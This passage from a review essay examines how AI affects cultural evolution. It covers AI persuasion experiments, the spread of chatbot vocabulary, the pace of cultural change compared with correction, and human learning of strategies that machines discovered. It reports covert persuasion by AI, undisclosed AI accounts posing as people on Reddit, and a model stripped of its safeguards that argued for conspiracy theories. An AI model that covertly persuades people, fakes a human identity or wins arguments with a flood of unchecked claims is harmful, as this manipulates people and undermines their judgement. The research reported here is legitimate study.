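### What gets past the filters

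Cultural attraction keeps culture recognisably human, but a form that suits human minds can still be bad for people. Nettle describes an experiment by Eriksson and Coultas that measured separately which stories people chose to read and how they changed a story when retelling it. Both the choices and the changes favoured more disgusting content. People have good evolutionary reasons to notice filth and disease, but a culture full of revolting stories does not make anyone healthier. The salty soup is another example, as is an app built to hold its users' attention, which succeeds because it fits human psychology.

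Evolved filters may also work poorly when the speaker is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who disagreed. A language model wrote all the partner's replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many considered an AI's opinions fixed and saw no point in trying to change them. That belief is reasonable, but it led people to do less of the arguing that helps them test a claim.

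Telling people that a machine wrote something doesn't reliably make them more careful either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans who read messages about public policy. The messages changed their views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, and most participants believed the label. This is compatible with Tomaino's result, since readers can't argue with a printed message under either label.

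Many of the cues that vigilant listeners rely on are easy for a machine to produce. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that people mostly tell the truth because listeners would catch them if they didn't. That threat depends on the speaker having a reputation to lose, but a new AI-created account has none, and its operator can soon replace it. Undisclosed AI accounts debated with real users in a Reddit field experiment that its unnamed researchers abandoned after an ethical outcry. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the accounts' comments for the personal identities they adopted and the signs of authority they displayed. Readers can rarely check whether a stranger online has the experience or job they mention.

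### Machines against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested these filters in nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

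The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points and the AI systems by about 13, compared with a chat about something non-political. Forty-three debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had outperformed them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still raised agreement by 4 points less than the AI did. None of the 275 people compared individually with AI in the first two studies was more persuasive than the AI average, after allowing for chance.

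The AI's advantage came from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. Similarly, in the dinner example, a teacher who shows more meals can overcome a stronger expectation.

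Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes earlier findings of this kind as good news about human rationality, since evidence and argument are what persuade people. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, supports him. An AI reduced these beliefs just as well when it only supplied facts and counterarguments as when it was trying to persuade, but did much worse when it had to persuade without them. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference.

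However, people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned just as much when the claims were inaccurate. So people do respond to reasons, but in a fast conversation they judge whether something looks like evidence, which is a much easier test for a machine to pass than whether it is true. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that people can learn to be somewhat more careful.

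In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. These experiments measure influence rather than harm, and AI persuasion can do good, such as by increasing donations to charity.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid to finish it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use, with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had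 an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance between one person's view and the average). On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the change was 1 percentage point. The one open conversation changed attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users listen to a whole argument.

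Vigilance may not be the only reason for this result. The covert chatbot could argue its case only when users brought up economic policy, which most people do not do very often, so they may have encountered few arguments to resist. The open conversation had a large effect even though people knew its purpose. Together, the findings suggest that inattention protects people's political views at least as much as critical judgement does. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no sign outside experiments of the influence expected from laboratory results, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology.

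Inattention protects people less when the chatbot's subject comes up every time. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied covert advertising with 2,012 people choosing an e-book, either through a search engine or with a chatbot's help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases. Someone who asks a chatbot what to read has raised the subject and may have no opinion to defend. Much of culture consists of choices like this, about what to read, cook or wear, and people have less reason to be on guard about them than about taxes.

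### From one conversation to a changed culture

A change of 1 point in eight weeks would matter if it continued for decades. If the covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks and none of the effect faded, they would move by about 0.22 standard deviations in a year and 2.2 in ten years. That would turn a fairly typical opinion into an extreme one.

Most of the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The increase in donations had also disappeared. If covert persuasion faded at a steady rate that left 14% after ten months, each new round of persuasion would mostly replace what had been lost. The total effect would level off at around 0.11 standard deviations, only about three times the eight-week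 effect.

But the effect of persuasion may not fade at a steady rate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with an older model remained after one month. If the effect faded steadily and 14% remained after ten months, about 82% would remain after one. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that most of the loss happens early and that a small remainder lasts. If repeated persuasion adds to that remainder, slow change could accumulate well beyond 0.11, though no experiment has run long enough to test this.

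People also hold opinions partly because those around them do. People persuaded in an experiment go back to friends whose views haven't changed, which probably makes the effect fade faster. If a popular chatbot moved everyone slightly in the same direction, their friends would have moved too, and the effect on a culture could be larger than the effect on a person. The experiments can't measure this. The effect on a culture might also be smaller, if chatbots from rival companies pushed in different directions.

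Cultural fitness depends on whether a persuaded person goes on to persuade others, and the closest evidence on this is more reassuring. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. The first experiment used a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped below its starting level, though outside an experiment people would have to come across such a correction themselves.

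In a later experiment with 1,272 people and four newer models, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to post it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. Even the two models that increased favourable posts the most raised them by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. When the models followed the researchers' instructions, arguing against a theory changed posts about three times as much as arguing for it, although both changed private beliefs by similar amounts.

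Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This would be the kind of filter premise 2(a) requires, since a belief doesn't spread if people keep it to themselves. The filter may be weaker when the idea comes from a machine. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to share an opposing argument if they thought an AI had written it, perhaps because sharing it seemed less like supporting the other side.

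These were stated intentions, and Costello and colleagues deliberately kept participants from publishing anything in favour of a conspiracy theory. None of the experiments tracked an idea as it spread from person to person after an AI had persuaded someone of it. Researchers therefore know how much an AI can change the views of the person it talks to, but have no estimate of how many other people then adopt the idea.

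## How fast culture changes and how fast harm is corrected

The damage a harmful practice does depends on how quickly it spreads compared with how quickly something stops it. According to premise 5, AI makes culture change faster than people can develop defences. According to premise 2(b), one thing that used to stop bad practices was the failure of the groups that kept them. Researchers have measured the speed of cultural change in several ways but have much less evidence about the speed of correction.

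### Arrowheads, pots and finches

Most people assume that culture evolves faster than bodies do, but nobody had compared the two systematically until Perreault (2012) did so in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*. He collected 573 rates of change in objects that archaeologists study, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the size of longhouses. He compared them with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals, using a unit called the darwin:

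rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) ÷ Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average measurements at the start and end, ln is the natural logarithm, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. The logarithms turn the change into a proportion, so researchers can compare how fast pots and longhouses change despite their different sizes. If the average arrowhead in a region grows from 40 to 44 millimetres in a century, the rate is about 950 darwins.

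The measured rate depends heavily on the time between measurements. Suppose the arrowheads shrink back to 40 millimetres over the next century. Each century gives a rate of 950 darwins, but the two centuries together give zero. Objects also have practical limits, since an arrowhead that keeps growing eventually won't fly. Longer intervals therefore include more reversals and standstills, which make change look slower. In Perreault's data, the typical rate for artefacts falls to about a quarter each time the interval grows tenfold.

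Once he allowed for this, he found that artefacts and animal bodies both change by about 1% over a month or so. Over a year, artefacts change by 2.2% and bodies by about 1.5%. Over a thousand years, the figures are 42% and 6%, so the gap is small at first and grows with time. The yearly rate cannot last, because an arrowhead that grew by 2.2% every year for a thousand years would end up billions of times longer.

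Claims that culture is speeding up are harder to assess because archaeologists usually measure recent objects over shorter intervals than ancient ones, which makes recent change look faster even if the underlying pace is the same. Comparing three years of AI with three centuries of printing has the same problem.

Perreault's method may also miss the fastest changes. He used only cases with good evidence of continuity, and when a community's pots change completely within a decade, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters changed their style or different people moved in. He also warns that his results may not apply to norms or political institutions, which matter more than pots to the argument about AI.

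### Songs, cars and novels

In a 2020 study, Lambert, Leroi and colleagues measured how fast modern culture changes. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they used 17,094 American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models from 1950 to 2010, 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles from a British medical journal. They tracked characteristics such as loud guitars, engine power and how much novelists wrote about grief, and compared their rates of change with those of some of the fastest-evolving wild animals that biologists have studied for decades, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth. Most of the cultural characteristics changed no faster than the animals did.

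ZME Science reports that about a quarter of the characteristics kept returning to an average. Leroi thinks this happens because people like a moderate amount of novelty. After a few years without guitar rock, a guitar song sounds fresh and others imitate it, until listeners tire of the sound again.

In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the comparison is unfair because the animals have a new generation roughly every year. He asks how fast moths would evolve if they lived as long as people. Leroi agrees that even slow-changing culture evolves faster than human biology, but thinks a year is also about the right generation time for songs, because a new song takes roughly that long to inspire others. Perreault's comparison is more useful for premise 5, because the people who have to respond to cultural change have human lifespans. Leroi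 also expects that computers, which the study left out for lack of data, would have changed much faster than any animal.

Individual works can come and go faster while their general character stays the same. In *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, Schneider and Gros (2019) found that albums used to take more than a month to climb to number one. Now they either enter the chart at number one or never reach it, and the number of chart-topping albums has risen from about a dozen a year to about 40. This is compatible with Leroi's result if the new albums resemble the old ones.

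Large institutions change far more slowly. *Is there a typical rate of cultural evolution?* (2024) describes research by Wand and colleagues, who estimated that societies developing in isolation took about 2,500 years on average to reach high levels of social complexity. No single rate can therefore describe all of culture, and we can infer little about its other parts from evidence that AI has accelerated one.

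### Words that people picked up from chatbots

The best measurements of AI-linked change concern vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, most famously "delve", much more often than people did. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that such words became more common in the abstracts of machine learning papers and in conference talks. But speakers may read from scripts that a chatbot helped write, so this does not show that anyone's own vocabulary has changed.

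Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for the same words in unscripted speech. The 2026 version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes, which they selected with a program trained to recognise spontaneous conversation. To identify words that language models use more than people do, they had several models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and checked which words became more common.

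They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They combined words that the models neither overused nor underused into a mixture whose use had risen and fallen in step with "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If "delve" became more common than the mixture after the release, ChatGPT was the likely cause.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above this baseline 13 to 18 months after the release. It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the evidence for education was weaker. It did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common, but words the models avoided did not become rarer.

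The rise of "delve" was fast, but not unprecedented. It comes to about 280,000 darwins, the unit Perreault uses, which is roughly fifteen times his typical rate for such a short interval. His fastest case, metal arrowheads in Saskatchewan, reached about 615,000. The comparison is rough, because a rare word can double in frequency much more easily than an arrowhead can double in length, and "delve" is an extreme example.

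Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". A few minutes later, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary. People scrutinise claims, but they don't seem to scrutinise word choice in the same way, perhaps because copying a word rarely harms them.

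The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell below the baseline in every kind of podcast where it had clearly risen. By then, people had begun to joke about the word as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may have avoided it to keep from sounding artificial. OpenAI's later models also used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed above their baselines. These words are less well known as signs of AI writing, which suggests that people correct a habit more readily once they can recognise it.

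### Change that machines caused, and whether it matters

Culture would have kept changing without AI, so a change that follows the arrival of chatbots is not necessarily due to them. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) define the machine's contribution as the difference between the language people use and the language they would have used if nobody had adopted anything a machine wrote. The mixture of words that Yakura and colleagues built is one way to estimate this difference.

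They review studies estimating that AI processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by late that year AI had helped to write up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases. But they point out that text people ignore changes nothing, however much of it there is. They also point out that if a machine writes just what a person would have written, the language stays the same but depends more on machines. Comparing word frequencies would not reveal this dependence. It would be a small example of the weaker conclusion, in which people lose influence over a culture that still serves them.

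Small effects can also add up. Suppose an organisation replaces 5% of its remaining original standard phrases each year with ones a chatbot suggests, and keeps the new ones. After ten years, about 40% of its standard phrases would come from the chatbot, although the change in any one year would be hard to notice.

None of this evidence shows harm to people. Whether a podcaster says "delve" or "explore" makes no difference to anyone's health or happiness. The closest thing to a welfare effect that Yakura and colleagues mention is social stigma. Chatbots help non-native speakers write formal English, but those speakers may now seem less competent if they use words that others associate with AI. Yakura and colleagues worry that more important habits of thought could spread the same way. Their experiment makes that plausible, since participants adopted words without noticing, but the experiment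 tested only words. People might resist an association that affected how they treated their children or their health, because its consequences would be more obvious.

### How groups weed out bad practices

In cultural group selection, cultural variants spread because the groups that hold them outlast, outgrow or are imitated by other groups. This works only if groups stay different from one another even though people move between them. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that groups stay distinct because newcomers tend to adopt the majority's customs and face punishment if they don't.

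A group can fail in this sense without its members dying. Richerson and colleagues describe wars between clans in the New Guinea highlands in which most of the losers survived, fled and joined other clans. The defeated clan's customs disappeared because nobody practised them together any more. They also describe the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-herding peoples of what is now South Sudan. Nuer marriage payments helped hold larger tribes together, so the Nuer could raise larger forces. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and absorbed many Dinka.

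*Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives a clan extinction rate of 10% every 25 years for the New Guinea wars. From such rates, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, concluded that a single custom that benefits groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

A simple calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose that clans with a good custom never fail, 10% of the others fail every 25 years, and surviving clans of both kinds divide to fill the gaps. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by about 11% every 25 years. At that pace, the custom needs about 520 years to go from half of all clans to 90%, and about 1,040 years to go from 10% to 90%. The custom would spread more slowly if clans with it sometimes failed too.

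Premise 2(b) therefore describes a very slow safeguard, and one that protects groups rather than the people in them. The Nuer custom spread because it helped the Nuer win territory, and there is no reason to think it made anyone's life more pleasant. A practice that makes people miserable but willing to fight could spread the same way.

### Copying the neighbours

A group can also copy a more successful neighbour without waiting to fail, which is much faster. This works best for practices that outsiders can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of lobster-fishing gangs, which can see the radio antennas on their neighbours' boats and buy their own. Good bookkeeping is hidden from other gangs, so it might spread only because gangs without it go out of business.

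Critics doubt that copying belongs in a theory of group selection. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* points out that when people imitate another group or move to it, they are making decisions, and no selection occurs in the biological sense. For the argument about AI, this means that if most correction happened because people noticed that others lived better and copied them, it depended on individual judgement, which is premise 2(a), and premise 2(b) explains less of it.

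Critics also question whether groups stay distinct enough for selection to act on them. The theory often relies on people conforming to those around them, but *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which conformity hinders the spread of helpful behaviour, and notes that critics doubt people conform blindly when doing so is against their interests. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny raises a problem similar to Nettle's, that customs with many sources have no clear line of descent for selection to act on. If the critics are right, fewer harmful practices disappeared through the failure of groups than premise 2(b) suggests, and AI would have a weaker safeguard to remove.

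### Hanson's warning about modern culture

Hanson accepts that group selection used to keep cultures functional, but argues that it has already weakened for reasons other than AI. A few centuries ago, the world had thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures. Each lived close to famine, disease and war, so bad customs could soon be fatal. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged many of these into a few very large cultures, which are rich and peaceful enough to survive mistakes that would once have destroyed them. Norms and values within each culture also change faster than before. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, meaning change with little left to correct it.

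The Price equation implies that selection between groups weakens as merging makes them less varied. Merging also leaves fewer groups whose failures others can learn from. If 10% of a thousand clans fail every 25 years, a hundred fail each generation and the survivors can learn from them. If there were only five cultures, failing at the same rate, one would fail every 50 years on average, and each failure could affect more than a billion people.

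Hanson's main evidence of trouble is falling birth rates, but small families do not by themselves show that people are worse off. His standard is what helps a culture and its members survive and multiply, and harsh selection also favored conquest and slavery where they helped a culture survive and grow. Far fewer children die now than three centuries ago, so welfare has risen during the period when he thinks selection weakened. He could reply that societies can live well for a long time on inherited customs while slowly losing them. That is possible, but it would be hard to tell apart from ordinary progress until something went wrong.

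The trends could also reverse. Communities such as the Amish are growing, and over several generations they could restore some of the lost variety. Large cultures can also split. Part of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring recent change over shorter intervals, an effect Perreault found for artefacts, but that would not explain why cultures are merging.

Hanson thinks AI might help with this problem by making it easier to trace the long-term effects of different customs, so that people could compare them before a whole society failed. It might also allow small communities to prosper without adopting the habits of large ones. But if people everywhere consult the same few models, AI could reduce variety further. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that users of one model choose from the same limited range of suggestions, so their choices tend to push the language in the same direction.

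### Harmful customs that nobody can leave

Faster feedback helps only if people can act on it. *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* (Barrett and Armstrong, 2023) discusses customs that persist although everyone would be better off without them. In a community with blood feuds, a family that refuses to take revenge looks weak and invites further attacks, so each family continues the feud even if all of them hate it. Displays of religious devotion that require sacrifice can escalate similarly, as people compete to prove their sincerity.

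Barrett and Armstrong call this "the back of the invisible hand", after Adam Smith's metaphor for how self-interest can benefit everyone. This problem weakens premise 2(a), because people may see exactly how a practice harms them and still have good reason to keep it. AI could create a mild version of the problem if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people who avoid AI end up with less company.

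Barrett and Armstrong also discuss harm that crosses group boundaries. Greenhouse gases from one country warm all the others, so a country that cuts its emissions suffers from climate change almost as much as one that doesn't. Group selection can't correct this, because it relies on careful groups doing better than careless ones. It also wouldn't correct a harmful idea that reached every group through a chatbot used worldwide. Barrett and Armstrong conclude that nothing in cultural evolution guarantees human wellbeing, and that people have to intervene deliberately.

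### Law, schools and moderation

Deliberate correction can end a harmful custom that individuals can't end by refusing to take part. If the police enforce a law against revenge killing, it protects families who want to stop, and it applies to everyone at once. But lawmakers first have to learn about a harm, agree on its cause and overcome those who profit from it. Researchers had firmly linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, but the US Surgeon General did not report on it until 1964. The share of American adults who smoked did not fall to half its 1964 level until about 2005.

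Education is slow for a different reason. If schools changed their lessons tomorrow, a child starting at five would finish the new curriculum at eighteen, and even then most adults would never have studied it. Short courses for adults work sooner but reach only the people who take them.

Moderation and software changes can be much faster. A website can remove a post within minutes, and a company that controls a model can change how it behaves for every user. OpenAI switched off GPT-4o about four months after cases of spiral personas began to multiply, although it did so while launching a new model, not specifically in response to the personas. But a quick decision leaves less time to find out whether a new idea is harmful or merely unfamiliar. A company may also have little reason to remove something harmful that keeps its customers interested.

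### Doubling times and response times

A variant's doubling time is how long it takes for the number of carriers to double. If a correction arrives after a certain response time, the number of carriers by then is:

starting carriers × 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this to a harmful variant that starts with 1,000 carriers in a world of 8 billion people. The doubling times are assumptions. A month might suit a pattern that chatbots promote, a year might suit a fashion, and 25 years might suit a custom that spreads mainly within and between families.

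| Correction | Response time | Source of the response time | Carriers if doubling takes a month | Carriers if doubling takes a year | Carriers if doubling takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company changes its model | 4 months | One case, GPT-4o | 16,000 | 1,260 | 1,010 |
| People notice and avoid it | 18 months | One case, "delve" | 262 million | 2,830 | 1,040 |
| A new law | 5 years | Assumed | Everyone | 32,000 | 1,150 |
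| A new school curriculum | 13 years | Assumed, from the length of schooling | Everyone | 8.2 million | 1,430 |
| Copying better-off groups | 50 years | Assumed | Everyone | Everyone | 4,000 |
| Failure of groups | 500 years | Lower end of the New Guinea estimate | Everyone | Everyone | 1 billion |

Real variants don't keep doubling at a steady pace, because the people most likely to adopt them usually do so first. "Everyone" therefore means the variant has had time to reach everyone who is open to it. Response times also vary with the variant. People may notice a fast-spreading one sooner because there is more of it to notice.

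A correction also has to be strong enough to stop the spread once it arrives. If the number of carriers doubles every month, half of them would have to give up the variant each month to keep the number steady. If it doubles every 25 years, about 3% giving it up each year is enough. At the New Guinea rate, at most 10% of the groups with a harmful custom fail every 25 years, so group failure can't stop a custom from spreading if its carriers would otherwise double in less than about 165 years.

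Fashions, remedies and religious movements have often spread faster than that without AI, so the failure of groups could never have been the main protection against them. Premise 2(b) is plausible mainly for customs that pass slowly from one group to another, such as ways of organising marriage or government. For everything else, people have had to rely on noticing the harm, copying others who avoided it, or passing laws.

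This makes the argument about AI depend less on premise 2(b) and more on premise 5. If AI shortened a variant's doubling time from a year to a month, laws and schools would respond after the variant had finished spreading, instead of fairly early in its spread. Companies and alert users might still respond in time. But nobody has measured a doubling time for a harmful idea that AI spreads, so this effect of AI remains an assumption.

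The table also leaves out how long a harm takes to appear. Suppose the salty soup takes twenty years to cause enough strokes for doctors to become suspicious. If the recipe's reach doubled every year, it would have reached a billion people by then, before anyone had begun to draft a law. If it doubled every month, it would have reached everyone within two years, but doctors would not become suspicious for another eighteen. Faster spread therefore makes the most difference for harms that appear within months or a few years, because when harms take longer, even an ordinary fashion spreads faster than people can find out what it does to them.

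## When machines invent, pass on and select culture for people

AI systems can take over making, passing on and choosing culture, as in premise 3, while people remain the audience. Researchers can study this by comparing what people do with and without a machine. Some of their experiments also measure whether learning from a machine leaves people better off.

### Inventor, transmitter and selector

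Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) divide the influence of machines on culture into variation, transmission and selection, and illustrate each with a real system.

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making its most famous move. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned by playing itself 4.9 million times in three days. Professionals began to play better soon afterwards, and some of their new moves resembled neither older human play nor AlphaGo's.

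ChatGPT is an example of a machine that transmits culture. It learned from a vast amount of human writing and passes parts of it on to anyone who asks. It can answer a student's questions as a teacher would, but it can also alter what it passes on, for instance by assuming that a nurse is a woman.

The "who to follow" feature on X, formerly Twitter, selects culture by influencing whom people learn from, though it adds no ideas. It mostly benefited users who were already the most popular.

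Much of the rest of the framework consisted of forecasts. These included tentative conjectures that machines might crowd people out of creative work and that, as models learn from machine-made content, selection among such content could become the main driver of cultural evolution. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still treat the effect of recommendation algorithms on cultural diversity and social norms as an open question.

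Book publishing gives some idea of how fast machines can take over production. Reimers and Waldfogel found that books written with AI assistance rose from almost none in 2022 to more than half of new releases in 2025 (reported in Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*). New releases on Amazon roughly tripled, so the number of books written without AI may not have fallen. It would be unchanged if two-thirds of the new total involved AI.

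The average book got worse, but there were more moderately good ones. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the value readers get from books, beyond what they pay, rose by about 7%. By this measure, readers gained slightly as machines took over a large share of production. But the measure is based on what people are willing to pay, so a gripping book would raise it even if the book left its readers worse off.

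### A strategy that people copied and then lost

A machine's discovery can have a lasting effect on a culture only if people keep passing it on. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 177 participants. Each participant saw a map of six locations joined by arrows and planned a route of eight moves. Each arrow added or subtracted points, from a gain of 140 to a loss of 100. Before planning a route, participants watched the previous player's route and saw its score.

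People tend to dismiss a route once they see a big loss on it, even when larger gains follow. The team designed an algorithm that was about as good at the game as a person but had the opposite tendency. They made it the second player in half of their 1,600 eight-player chains.

On maps where avoiding losses was a mistake, the first person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and after that the advantage was gone. Participants copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's routes than from human routes with the same score. Prejudice against machines doesn't explain this, because participants didn't know which routes came from the algorithm. They also copied less from human routes that included big losses.

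We would expect this from Griffiths and Kalish's mathematics, in which a chain of learners gradually replaces an unfamiliar custom with one they find more natural. Selection could not preserve the algorithm's strategy because each player had exactly one successor.

The result may understate the influence of real AI systems, because the algorithm appeared only once in each chain. In a simulation by the same team, some of the improvement lasted when algorithms kept appearing at random points. This repeated exposure is closer to how people encounter AI when they consult a chatbot every day.

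### A strategy that people kept

A larger experiment, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), had a different outcome. The researchers recruited 1,155 people for a similar game with ten moves, in which players discovered the network as they went. A player who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points, by gaining 200 on every move. The best strategy earned 2,650, by accepting three losses of 50 to reach a part of the network where each of the other seven moves gained 400.

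The team set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. The machines practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while the people in the first generation had time for six networks. Participants in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched their chosen player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network themselves. Nobody played the same network twice, so participants had to learn a general strategy instead of memorising a route.

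In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people in every generation used the machines' strategy. In the other six, at least one person learned it directly from a machine, but the strategy disappeared before the end. Only one of the 600 people in the 15 human-only populations discovered it. That person did so in the fourth generation, and four others learned it.

Many participants understood what they had learned. In each generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% wrote that they deliberately accepted losses. People who could learn directly from the machines scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in human-only populations, but the difference fell to 229 by the last generation.

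Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can last if it is hard for people to find, possible for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. In their pilot studies, people found the simple strategies without help, while strategies that needed a long and precise sequence of moves were too hard to learn and pass on.

The ability to choose a teacher probably explains much of the difference from the 2022 result. About 87% of participants chose the highest scorer available, and 90% of those in the second generation chose a machine. By the last generation of the mixed populations, every participant's chain of teachers led back to a machine. An earlier version of the study, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), includes a simulation in which machines made no lasting difference if learners chose their teachers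 at random. But the later experiment also used three machines in each mixed population instead of one, and its machines were much better than people at the game.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

The later experiment was a favourable test of whether machine-made culture serves people. Scores were accurate, appeared immediately, and measured what the players were trying to achieve. Participants' pay depended partly on their own score and partly on how well the people who learned from them did, so they had a reason to pass on what worked. The team also removed about 9% of the networks, in which avoiding losses would have been the better strategy. Under these conditions, a strategy's spread was strongly linked to its benefit to people, even though a machine had invented the strategy.

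If the players were cooks scored on how much guests enjoyed their soup, learners would still choose to learn from the highest scorer. If that were a machine with the saltiest recipe, the same process would spread a harmful practice, because the score measures taste but not the effect on blood pressure. An experiment in which the visible score differed from what players really gained would test decoupling much more directly.

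The team's simulations come closer to medicine, where people find it hard to tell what works. When rewards were so noisy that learners could not identify the best performers, the good strategy did not spread. Brinkmann and colleagues also acknowledge that people sometimes have good reasons not to explore a strategy, such as ethical objections, and that a machine may find it anyway.

### Four centuries of Go

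Go meets the three conditions outside the laboratory, since players can see who wins and can study the machine's moves. *Computers and chess masters* describes research that found the quality of professionals' decisions was fairly stable until a free program based on the new methods appeared in early 2017. Their decision quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved the most. Players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the program and, unlike their peers outside, did not improve significantly, which is good evidence that AI caused the improvement. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) adds that players learned to stop simplifying positions too early.

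AI has had less effect on which openings people choose. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed more than 118,000 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He measured how much the mix of opening moves changed from one period to the next. The rate of change rose sharply in 2018 but soon returned to its earlier level, and no major new family of openings appeared. In the early 1930s, by contrast, young professionals introduced many radically new openings.

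The effect was small partly because human players had already found good openings through centuries of trial and error, which left less for machines to correct. Machines that taught themselves the game arrived at many of the same openings.

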